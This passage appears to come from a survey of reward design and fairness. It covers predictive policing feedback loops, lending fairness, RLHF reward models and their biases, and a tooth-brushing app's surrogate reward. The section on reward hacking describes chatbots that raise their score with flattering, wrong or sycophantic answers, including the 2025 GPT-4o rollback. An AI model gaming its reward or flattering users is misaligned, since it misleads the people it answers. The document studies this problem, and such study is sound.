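Police records have a similar gap, because officers mostly discover crimes in the places they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) models this with an urn that holds a red ball for each crime discovered in one district and a blue ball for each crime discovered in another. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

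Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 60% of the time in the red district and 50% of the time in the blue one. If half the balls are red, about 55% of new balls will be red. If 90% are red, the share is 0.9 × 0.6/(0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 92%. Red's share of new balls always exceeds its current share, so in the long run nearly all patrols go to the red district. If the districts had equal crime rates, an initial imbalance of 60 to 40 would persist on average, however much data the patrols collected.

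Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to count discoveries from heavily patrolled districts less often. After discovering a crime, the police draw a second ball and update the urn only if its colour differs from that of the district they patrolled. With p as the share of red balls, new red and blue balls then arrive in the ratio

0.6p(1 − p) : 0.5(1 − p)p = 6 : 5,

which matches the difference in crime rates. SELLF's weights do much the same job. Crimes that residents report themselves also weaken the feedback, though in this model they don't remove it.

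### The price of fairness in the short and long run

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) examines how much profit a lender must give up to be fair, a question raised by SELLF's lower profit. The lender must keep the difference between two groups' average scores below a limit. The paper defines the price of fairness as the largest share of profit the lender can lose because of this limit, across all possible populations.

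In a single round of lending, the price approaches 100% as the limit on the gap approaches zero. This holds even when the groups have almost identical scores, as long as the lender avoids loans that both lose money and lower scores. It could happen, for example, when the gap is already at the limit and only the better-off group contains profitable borrowers. Lending to them raises their scores and widens the gap, so the lender has to refuse most of them.

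Over many rounds, the lender can also lend to people like those in the 70% row of the earlier example, who lose it money at first but tend to improve. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple policies of this kind keep the long-term price low, and they call the trade-off "largely an artifact of the short horizon". However, their model has only one lender. A real bank that invests in a borrower may lose her to a competitor once her score is good, which weakens its incentive to invest.

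In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask whether a fairer policy can end up better for the lender too. They consider lenders who choose how much weight to give fairness by comparing policies on historical data. On those data, a fairer policy is always worse for the lender. After deployment, however, each policy helps change the population it is applied to, so a policy with a higher fairness weight may do at least as well on both fairness and the lender's outcome, and better on one of them.

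When fairness means reducing the burden on the worse-off group, they prove that this happens if accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point makes that person less costly to the lender than refusing them would. The condition is plausible for lending because, although an applicant at break-even brings no expected profit now, she becomes a profitable customer if she repays, and the lender can refuse her next time if she defaults. When fairness means equalising the burden, the lender may also refuse more people in the advantaged group, so its gains from the disadvantaged group have to outweigh the loss from those refusals.

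On credit-score data, Valdrighi and colleagues found that small fairness weights were a poor choice for both sides when the lender's costs came only from the loans it made. This is consistent with the finding that equal approval can harm a group. In the made-up example, lending to applicants in the 70% row raises the small group's scores, but going on to lend to those in the 40% row lowers them. A moderate weight on fairness could produce the first result, and a strict rule could produce the second.

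A lender that measures its success by counting wrong refusals as well as defaults can appear to improve because its applicants have become less creditworthy. Applicants who will almost certainly default are easy to classify correctly, so the lender makes fewer mistakes even though the applicants are worse off.

### What real lending data would have to show

These findings about change over time all come from theory or simulation. The credit-score experiments start from real scores and repayment rates, but they assume how a loan changes a score. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending among other systems, describes its method as "what-if" analysis and notes that the results are only as good as the model of the environment.

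Liu and colleagues' reassurance about banks that simply maximise profit depends on the assumed penalty for default. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 300 points instead of 150, the borrower's break-even point would rise from two thirds to 80%, the same as the bank's in the example. With any larger penalty, the reassurance would no longer hold, because such a bank would make some loans that lower scores on average. Liu and colleagues also treat a refusal as harmless, although it may push someone towards a more expensive lender.

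Ordinary credit datasets can't settle these questions because, as Palit and colleagues point out, they are snapshots taken under one approval rule, with no repeated dealings and no change of policy. A researcher would need to follow the same people for years, including those the lender refused, and record their later applications, debts and income as well as their scores. The approval rule would also have to vary for reasons unrelated to the applicants, for example because a lender changed its cut-off in some regions before others.

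A lender could create some of this variation by randomly approving applicants near its break-even point, since those loans cost it almost nothing on average. But that would reveal little about people with a 40% chance of repaying, whose losses cause the harm in the equal-approval example. Palit and colleagues consider it unethical to test lending rules expected to hurt people, so researchers may have to rely on past changes in lending policy to study those borrowers.

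## Reward models trained on human preferences

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, so companies that train chatbots learn the reward from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its score becomes the chatbot's reward. The score is a proxy for what people want, and the two can differ even if every rater is honest and careful.

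### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on high-quality examples, which gives a reference model. They then have it write pairs of answers to many prompts, ask people to choose the better answer in each pair, and train the reward model on those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score well on the reward model.

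The reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. If one answer scores a point higher, its predicted chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them.

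In the last step the language model is the agent, its answer is the action, and the score is the reward. Developers look for the policy π that maximises

average score − β × KL(π, reference model).

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting far from ordinary language in pursuit of a high score. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

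reference probability × exp(score / β).

If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, that answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1.

### Seventy raters against thirty

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a brief answer and 30% prefer a detailed one. To predict this split, the reward model scores the brief answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. It would give the same difference if all the raters were undecided and each chose the brief answer 70% of the time. The brief answer might be a fair compromise for undecided raters, but if there are two groups, it disappoints the same 30% of people every time. The reward model can't distinguish these cases because it has no information about who made each choice.

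The last step of the pipeline can turn this mild preference into near-certainty. If the two answers start out equally likely, the trained model gives the brief answer 70% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time when β is 0.1.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, lapses of judgement, or the instructions the rater was following. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. If 80% of customers lose 1 unit of value from a mention and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 ×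 1 = 1.2 units, but responses that mention the grants lose 80% of comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The top-ranked answer may not be the one most raters prefer. If 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B scores 70% and A scores 60%, even though most raters put A first.

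| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer answer A. Without answer C in the data, A would have scored highest, so the ranking of two good answers can depend on which bad ones the raters also saw. Raters can also change the ranking by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would score highest.

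If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to the value of every answer, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average-value ranking from comparisons alone, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one to the other. They do not claim that average value is always the better target, since averaging can let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

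Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. One version of the model attributed 53% of the variation in value to the answers themselves, compared with 89% when trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% when trained only on the harmlessness data. The lower figure for the mixed data correctly indicated that the model was missing information about how the answers were judged.

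The range can also help with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, the best version reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. However, this cautious rule would not help the low-income students. The bottom of the range for mentioning the grant is a loss of 1 unit, so the chatbot would still leave it out.

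### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose to learn a separate reward model for each group of raters and train the chatbot to maximise

the lowest group's average score − β × KL(π, reference model).

The method can group raters without labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the chatbot in rounds, each time improving the score of whichever group currently has the lowest.

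One study used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes, and varied how many raters came from each, to show why a single reward model isn't enough.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy for the minority occurs by the time the majority is twice as large. At that ratio and above, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss, so training a chatbot to score higher on the model would often move its responses away from what the minority wants.

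In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. A language model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while one trained with the max–min method wrote short, positive ones. The test was fairly easy because a single review can satisfy both groups.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4 compared answers from chatbots trained in different ways with the original model's. For one pair of preferences, the max–min chatbot won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A chatbot trained on a single reward model from a ten-to-one mix of raters won 55.1% and 45.1%. However, the max–min chatbot seems to have been trained on an even mix, and the single-reward chatbot trained on an even mix won 56% and 52%. With only 50 test prompts, differences of a few points could easily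 be due to chance. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that the max–min method serves a minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrinks, presumably because the minority's reward model has less data to learn from.

Deciding who is worst off is also difficult. In the Pell Grant example, suppose an answer that leaves out the grant scores 0 for both groups, and one that mentions it scores 10 for low-income students and −1 for the others. Under the max–min rule, the model leaves the grant out, because mentioning it would take the better-off students below zero. Subtracting 10 from both of the low-income group's scores changes none of the predictions about their choices, but they now score −10 when the grant is left out. Ignoring the KL penalty, the model then mentions the grant in about 91% of answers. Comparisons don't show where to set zero for each group, so the designer has to make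 that judgement separately.

### Answers in African American Language

Reward models may also be less accurate for some groups because the training data contain little of their language. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested this for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The study used 1,843 non-programming examples from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Software converted all three into AAL with rules that AAL speakers had checked.

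The researchers ran 17 reward models on both versions. All 17 were less accurate on the AAL version, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model preferred a refusal if the prompt and answers were in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that gave out a PIN if they were in AAL.

Mire and colleagues also found that all the models scored mainstream English answers higher on average than matching answers in AAL, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The models did so even when the prompt was in AAL, so a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

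The results were different for human-written text. On 2,365 matched pairs, mostly from social media, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two showed no clear preference. Part of the penalty in the main test may therefore reflect awkward conversions. AAL speakers had rated the output of the pronunciation rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, though 4.69 for preserving meaning. The test on human-written text also has limits, because the text came without prompts and differed from the answers reward models normally score.

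The drop in accuracy is a problem on almost any view of fairness, if the conversions kept the meaning. The preference for mainstream replies is harder to judge. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Some users may want a reply in their own dialect and others may find it presumptuous, so the researchers want AAL speakers to have a say in whether a chatbot replies in AAL.

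Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent bias. She gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in both dialects, with the same correct answer, so any difference in score had to come from the problem's wording. Eight models showed a significant difference on average. But across all ten, the scores favoured mainstream English on algorithm problems and AAL on logic and planning, with no clear difference in mathematics. No effect was larger than a quarter of a standard deviation. The two studies' results are compatible because Elle changed only the problem, while Mire and colleagues also changed the answers being scored. Together they suggest that a fixed bonus would not correct for dialect.

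Unfairness between demographic groups may be common in reward models. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) tested reward models on expert-written text and found statistically significant unfairness in every one. The models that did best on standard tests also tended to be fairer.

### Preferences that no rater expressed

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, already trained on a vast amount of text. Christian and colleagues investigated whether that starting point affects the scores. They had ten leading reward models score possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". Two of the models came from the same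 developer and were trained on the same preference data, but their top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but then stopped closing with about 77,000 comparisons, and it largely disappeared with around 100,000 comparisons from another dataset. But models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the others after that much training, and a published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models differed after more than 630,000 comparisons. That pair used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model, which may explain why the gap lasted.

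The result shows that a reward model's scores can contain preferences that came from neither the raters nor the designer's instructions. Hiring a more representative group of raters would reduce such a bias only if there were enough comparisons to overcome it. Single words are a narrow test, however, and scoring "Freedom" above "Love" may do no harm.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

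Even a reward model that predicts raters' choices well can fail when a chatbot trains against it for too long. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a high score usually accompanies good quality early in training. Stronger optimisation leads the chatbot towards answers that were rare in the comparison data, where the scores are less reliable. Features such as length, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user often won raters' approval, and they are easier to increase than the quality of the reasoning.

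In a made-up example of this pattern, a language model gives one of three answers to a question. A careless answer has a score and a true value of 0, and a good answer has 2 for both. A flattering but wrong answer has a score of 3 but a true value of −2. The reference model gives these answers 50%, 49% and 1% of the time, respectively. The formula for the trained policy then gives the following averages.

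| β | Flattering answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.82 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 2.10 | 1.45 |
| 0.25 | 53% | 2.53 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 3.00 | −1.99 |

As the penalty weakens, the score keeps rising, while the true value peaks and then falls sharply. At first, most of the improvement comes from replacing careless answers with good ones. Once few careless answers remain, only flattery raises the score further. Developers can see the score but not the true value, so they need a separate check to know when to stop. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made curves of this shape well known, using a second reward model to stand in for people's true preferences.

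Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts. The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user may give a thumbs-up to a pleasant answer without knowing that it is wrong, so more of this feedback would not necessarily have corrected the problem.

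### Adding fairness constraints to the reward model

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) builds fairness into the reward model during training. The method, FARO, adds a penalty to the usual prediction error when the gap between groups exceeds a limit. The penalty has an adjustable weight, like the one in the lending simulations. FARO requires data that record which group each comparison belongs to.

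The main version of the constraint limits the gap between groups in q, the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answer people preferred. Suppose the limit is 0.05, and q is 0.72 for one group and 0.60 for another. Training can meet the limit by predicting the second group's choices better, raising its q to 0.67, or by predicting the first group's choices worse, lowering its q to 0.65. Either change satisfies the constraint, although the error term favours the first. Choi and colleagues call this constraint demographic parity, but it differs from equal approval rates in lending because it equalises how well the model predicts each group's preferences. Another version compares groups only among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

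They prove that the gap exceeds its limit by at most the sum of three terms. The first reflects how far training falls short of the best possible model, and the second shrinks with more rounds of training. The third shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data from that group. The guarantee assumes that the first term is small, which is hard to verify for a neural network.

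Choi and colleagues measured the results with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some questions give enough information to answer, while others are ambiguous and the right answer is "unknown". The table compares three small language models with FARO reward models built on them with the demographic parity constraint. A bias score closer to zero is better.

| Model | Accuracy, clear questions | Accuracy, ambiguous questions | Bias, ambiguous questions |
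|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 83.20% | 63.91% | 14.73 |
| with FARO | 83.93% | 63.20% | 6.81 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 71.92% | 42.14% | 11.91 |
| with FARO | 71.99% | 46.55% | 9.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 74.14% | 58.97% | 11.44 |
| with FARO | 75.11% | 59.18% | 9.11 |

Bias fell in all three cases with almost no loss of accuracy. The other constraints also reduced bias, and the largest loss of accuracy was about 2 points, for Phi-3-Mini on clear questions. But the comparison is with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same preferences without a constraint, so ordinary preference training might have produced some of the improvement.

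### Does a fairer reward model make a fairer chatbot?

Choi and colleagues argue that a chatbot trained on the FARO reward is at least as fair as one trained on an unconstrained reward, apart from a small error. They state this as a theorem, and their proof sketch relies on the idea that a smaller fairness gap in the reward model can't produce a larger one in the trained policy.

That idea does not hold in general. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 3 points above its rival for one group and 1 point above for another. It then predicts the two groups' choices with probabilities of 95% and 73%, a gap of 22 percentage points. A chatbot trained on these scores with β = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities for the two answers, gives both groups their preferred answer almost every time. If the score differences are instead 0.2 and −0.2, the reward model's gap is only 10 percentage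 points, but the chatbot gives the first group its preferred answer 88% of the time and the second group 12%. The example doesn't refute the theorem, because FARO's error term should usually keep it from choosing such a poor reward model. But it shows that a small gap in the reward model's predictions does not by itself ensure a small gap in the chatbot's behavior.

Choi and colleagues also bound how much less fair the chatbot can become than the reference model. The gap can grow by at most √(2 × KL). A KL divergence of 0.02 allows an increase of 0.2. At 0.5, the allowed increase is 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities, so the bound no longer places any limit on the increase.

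A neutral reward model can also leave an existing bias unchanged. Suppose the reference model calls an unnamed engineer "he" 80% of the time and "she" 20% of the time, and the reward model gives both versions the same score. The formula for the trained policy multiplies both probabilities by the same amount, so the split stays at 80 to 20 for any β. To change the split, developers would have to make the reward favour the rarer version or change the reference model.

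Choi and colleagues' experiments don't settle the matter, because they used their reward models to pick multiple-choice answers and to choose the best of ten sampled responses, which involves much less optimisation than training a chatbot. In the second test, choosing with FARO cut the average toxicity of Gemma's responses by between 54% and 81%, depending on the constraint, but by less than 10% for the other two models. *Idea: Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models* comes closer to a direct test. It trains a reward model whose scores contain as little information as possible about sensitive categories, and reports smaller disparities after reinforcement learning on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. It presents this as a demonstration that the approach is feasible.

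Any such test also depends on the benchmark. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues argued in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) that language models can be prejudiced against speakers of African American English even when they show no open prejudice against Black people. Both Elle and Mire et al. cite this work as a reason to doubt that preference training removes bias learned earlier. BBQ's questions mention social groups, so a model could learn to be careful whenever a group comes up and still treat people differently because of how they write. FARO's constraint is similarly limited because it equalises only the groups that the designer has labelled. Running matched texts in two dialects through the reward model and the finished chatbot would be a better test of covert bias, because the texts need not mention race.

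## Phone prompts for brushing and walking

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Its designers could measure their target to the second, unlike chatbot developers, but they chose to reward their algorithm for something else.

Twice a day, an hour before the user's usual morning and evening brushing times, Oralytics decides whether to send a motivational message. Each person uses it for 70 days, or 140 decisions. An electric toothbrush with sensors records the brushing that follows. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain how they designed the reward.

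### Brushing quality and the cost of a prompt

The target is the total, over all of a user's sessions, of

Q = min(B − P, 180),

where B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P is the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. Someone who brushes for 150 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 130, and a skipped session scores 0. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap at 180 removes any incentive to encourage over-brushing. The designers also considered how evenly people brush the four quarters of the mouth, but the toothbrush recorded this in only about 82% of pilot sessions, so they left it out. A user can therefore score well while neglecting some teeth.

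The algorithm learns from a surrogate reward, R = Q − C. The cost C is zero if the app sends no prompt. If it sends one,

C = ξ₁ × [B̄ > 111 and Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [Ā > 0.8],

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. B̄ is the user's average brushing quality over the last 14 decisions, and Ā is the share of those decisions at which the app sent a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent decisions, from about 11% for the latest to 4% for the oldest. The threshold of 111 seconds is the median brushing time in an earlier study.

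The ξ₁ term reflects a belief that people who already brush well tire of reminders sooner. The ξ₂ term applies to anyone who has received a large number of reminders. Trella and colleagues planned to set both to 100, so the penalty for a prompt would be 0, 100 or 200 seconds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user has recently averaged 115 seconds of brushing and received prompts at 60% of decisions. She would brush for 110 seconds without a prompt and 118 with one, so an algorithm rewarded with Q alone would send the prompt. Because she brushes well and has received prompts more than half the time, C is 100, and the expected surrogate reward is 18 with a prompt and 110 without one. For a user who averages 50 seconds and has received just as many prompts, C is zero, so any expected gain in Q favors sending another.

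A prompt is unlikely to add 100 seconds on average, so the penalty comes close to a ban on prompts. Its effect is weaker in practice because the algorithm fits the rewards with a linear model, which can't reproduce sharp thresholds, and because in the simulations it always kept the probability of a prompt between 10% and 90%.

### Why a different reward can serve the target better

Oralytics uses a contextual bandit, which ignores the effect of each action on the user's next state. But too many prompts may annoy people, who then stop responding. An algorithm that planned ahead would send a prompt only if

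gain in brushing now > loss in brushing later.

The bandit treats the right-hand side as zero, and the cost C replaces that zero with a rough estimate. Suppose a prompt adds 8 seconds to the next session but takes 1 second off each of the 14 after that. A bandit rewarded with Q would send the prompt, even though it reduces total brushing by 6 seconds. With a cost of 14, the bandit would not send it, and the user would brush more in total.

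An algorithm that planned ahead would have to learn how prompts change each user's later behaviour. Trella and colleagues didn't expect to have enough data for that, because brushing records are noisy and there are only 140 decisions per person. Gazi and colleagues add that exploration is risky with people, because someone who finds the messages badly timed may delete the app. Bandits also run more reliably, which matters in a clinical trial because the designers can't easily change the algorithm once the trial starts.

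The cost is meant to change what a short-sighted agent does, but it could mislead a far-sighted one because, unlike a potential-based shaping reward, it can change which policy is best. Suppose a prompt adds 20 seconds of brushing now and loses 14 later, for a net gain of 6. An agent that planned ahead would already count the 14 seconds, so a cost of 14 would make it count them twice, value the prompt at −8 and not send it. The surrogate reward is fitted to the algorithm as well as the goal, so a designer who upgrades the algorithm may need to change the reward too. Knox and colleagues' objection to tuning rewards by trial and error has less force here because Trella and colleagues judge every version by total brushing quality, not by the surrogate.

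### Tuning the cost for average and worse-off users

Trella and colleagues chose ξ₁ and ξ₂ by simulating trials with 72 users, each modelled on one of 13 people from an earlier study. Those people had skipped 48% of their brushing sessions. None had received prompts, so the team had to assume how much prompts would help. It also assumed that users who got too many prompts would respond less for at least a week. In the mildest version of this assumption, the effect of a prompt shrank by 20%, and in the most severe it disappeared.

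The team compared settings by the total brushing quality of the average user and of the user at the 25th percentile. Both measures were lowest in every version when there was no penalty. The simulation's design almost guaranteed this result, because the simulated users lost interest under exactly the conditions that trigger the penalty. The simulations show that the penalty helps if the designers are right about what annoys people, but they can't test that assumption.

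The best settings differed between the two measures. For the average user, higher values of both ξ₁ and ξ₂ worked better as annoyance became more severe. For the user at the 25th percentile, the best value of ξ₁ was zero. Trella and colleagues explain that users with low scores rarely brush well enough to trigger the ξ₁ penalty. That explains why they gain little from the penalty, but not why it might hurt them. One possible reason is that all users share a single reward model, so penalties for prompting good brushers could make the algorithm less likely to prompt poor ones.

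Trella and colleagues chose 100 for both values as a compromise, also considering how much each choice mattered and which simulated conditions seemed most important. This is a fairness decision, because brushing data can't determine how much the average user should give up to help someone who is worse off. The 25th percentile is a less strict standard than the max–min rule for chatbots. In a trial of 72 people, roughly the 17 who brush least could get worse without changing it. It also doesn't compare groups, so it wouldn't reveal whether the prompts worked less well for a group such as older users.

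### When brushing time is a safe guide to dental health

Oralytics uses a surrogate reward in place of brushing quality, and brushing quality in place of dental health. Designers can check how well the surrogate reward works because the toothbrush records brushing quality. Checking the link to dental health is much harder, because tooth decay and gum disease usually develop over years.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a drug by a quick measurement, called a surrogate outcome. The standard cautionary example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. CAST enrolled patients in whom the drugs had this effect and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. In 1991, Debra Echt and colleagues reported that 63 of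 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

This is an example of the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that helps to guard against it. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once one knows the surrogate, the treatment must provide no further information about the outcome:

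P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

Suppose 10% of people who brush well develop decay and 20% of those who brush badly do, whether or not they get prompts. If prompts raise the number of good brushers from 50 in 100 to 80, the expected number of cases falls from 15 to 12. Now suppose the app also makes people feel so well looked after that some skip the dentist, and the rates among its users rise to 18% for good brushers and 28% for bad ones. The expected number of cases is then 20, more than the 15 without prompts, even though more people brush well and good brushers still have less decay than bad ones. Prentice's condition fails because the app affects decay by a route other than brushing. In CAST, the drugs also suppressed the irregular beats but harmed patients in another way.

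Even if the condition holds for each person, the average can mislead. Suppose the risk of decay depends only on brushing time, and is 50% at 0 seconds, 20% at 60, and 10% at 120 or more. Of 100 people, 90 brush for 120 seconds and 10 for 60. Prompts lead the 90 to brush for 140 seconds but annoy the other 10 so much that they stop brushing. Average brushing time rises from 114 to 126 seconds, while the expected number of cases rises from 11 to 14. The 25th percentile wouldn't reveal the harm, because only the lowest tenth brush less.

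An association between brushing and healthy teeth isn't enough to justify the surrogate either. People who brush for longer may also eat less sugar or see a dentist more often. A trial that randomises prompts doesn't remove this problem, because people still choose how long to brush.

Brushing time is probably a safer surrogate than heart rhythm was in CAST. Brushing removes plaque and applies fluoride, and a phone message is unlikely to damage teeth directly. But Q rises as much when brushing time goes from 120 seconds to 180 as when it goes from 0 to 60, and the increase from 0 to 60 probably matters far more. To test the link, researchers would have to follow people with and without prompts long enough to compare their dental health.

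### Paying to measure the real outcome

Dental examinations cost more than toothbrush data, so a study may be able to afford only a few. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) proposes an algorithm for deciding when to pay for such a measurement. After each action, the algorithm observes a free surrogate and then decides whether to pay to measure the primary outcome, with a fixed budget for the whole run. The surrogate informs that decision, but the primary outcome remains the goal.

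For each decision, the algorithm predicts the outcome from the surrogate and other data. If it doesn't buy the measurement, it uses the prediction. If it does, it uses

prediction + (outcome − prediction)/ρ,

where ρ was the probability of buying. Suppose the prediction is 0.6, the outcome is 0.8 and ρ is 0.25. The algorithm uses 1.4 a quarter of the time and 0.6 the rest of the time, which averages 0.8, the correct value. This works even if the predictions are poor, although poor predictions make the estimates noisier.

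The algorithm is more likely to request a measurement when the policies it is comparing disagree about the action, and when the surrogate leaves more doubt about the outcome. If every policy would have sent the same prompt, a measurement wouldn't help choose between them.

Seeing the surrogate first can greatly reduce an algorithm's expected loss. Lee and Kosorok construct a problem in which the surrogate shows whether a measurement will be informative, but not which action is better. Each outcome lies between 0 and 1. With 10,000 decisions and 10 measurements, an algorithm that sees the surrogate first can keep its expected loss to at most 0.5, while one that has to decide beforehand loses at least 125 in the worst case.

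The tests used simulated data and records of people watching short videos. In the video test, the surrogate was whether someone watched for more than seven seconds, and the primary outcome was the proportion of the video they watched. The method was compared with a version that ignored the surrogate when choosing which outcomes to measure, and its advantage was clearest when it could measure 4–8% of outcomes. The advantage was less clear at the lowest budget, where early measurements used up most of the allowance, and at the highest budgets, where both versions had plenty of data.

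Lee and Kosorok mention mobile health as a motivation but didn't test their method on health data. The method assumes that each decision has its own outcome and that measuring that outcome doesn't affect what happens later. Neither assumption fits dental health well, because decay builds up over hundreds of brushing sessions and a visit to the dentist may itself lead people to brush more.

### A trial without a comparison group

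*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial of Oralytics, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. A fault in saving the data made seven patients' records unusable, leaving 72 for analysis. The toothbrushes recorded no brushing in 48% of sessions, but when people did brush, they averaged about 131 seconds. There was therefore more to gain from getting people to brush at all than from getting them to brush longer.

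On two occasions, the service that ran the algorithm went down for two days, affecting 23 and 24 participants. The system sent each phone a full 70-day schedule every morning, so the app could follow the last one it had received. In other failures, the system sent prompts at random with a probability of 50%. These backup rules were part of the revealed specification even though they didn't use the reward.

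The trial had only one arm, so every participant received the intervention (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024, *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*). It therefore can't show how the same people would have brushed without the app. They also received a new electric toothbrush and knew that it was recording them, and either could have improved their brushing. A decline over the 70 days wouldn't prove that the app had failed, because brushing might have declined more without it.

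The trial also did not compare the surrogate reward with Q, or the algorithm with a fixed schedule of prompts. But because the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt partly at random, with known probabilities, researchers can compare brushing after a prompt with brushing after no prompt in similar circumstances. They can also estimate how an untried policy would have done. Trella and colleagues planned to begin a second, randomised phase in spring 2025. A comparison group could show whether the app improves brushing, but researchers would also have to measure dental disease to learn whether the app prevents it.

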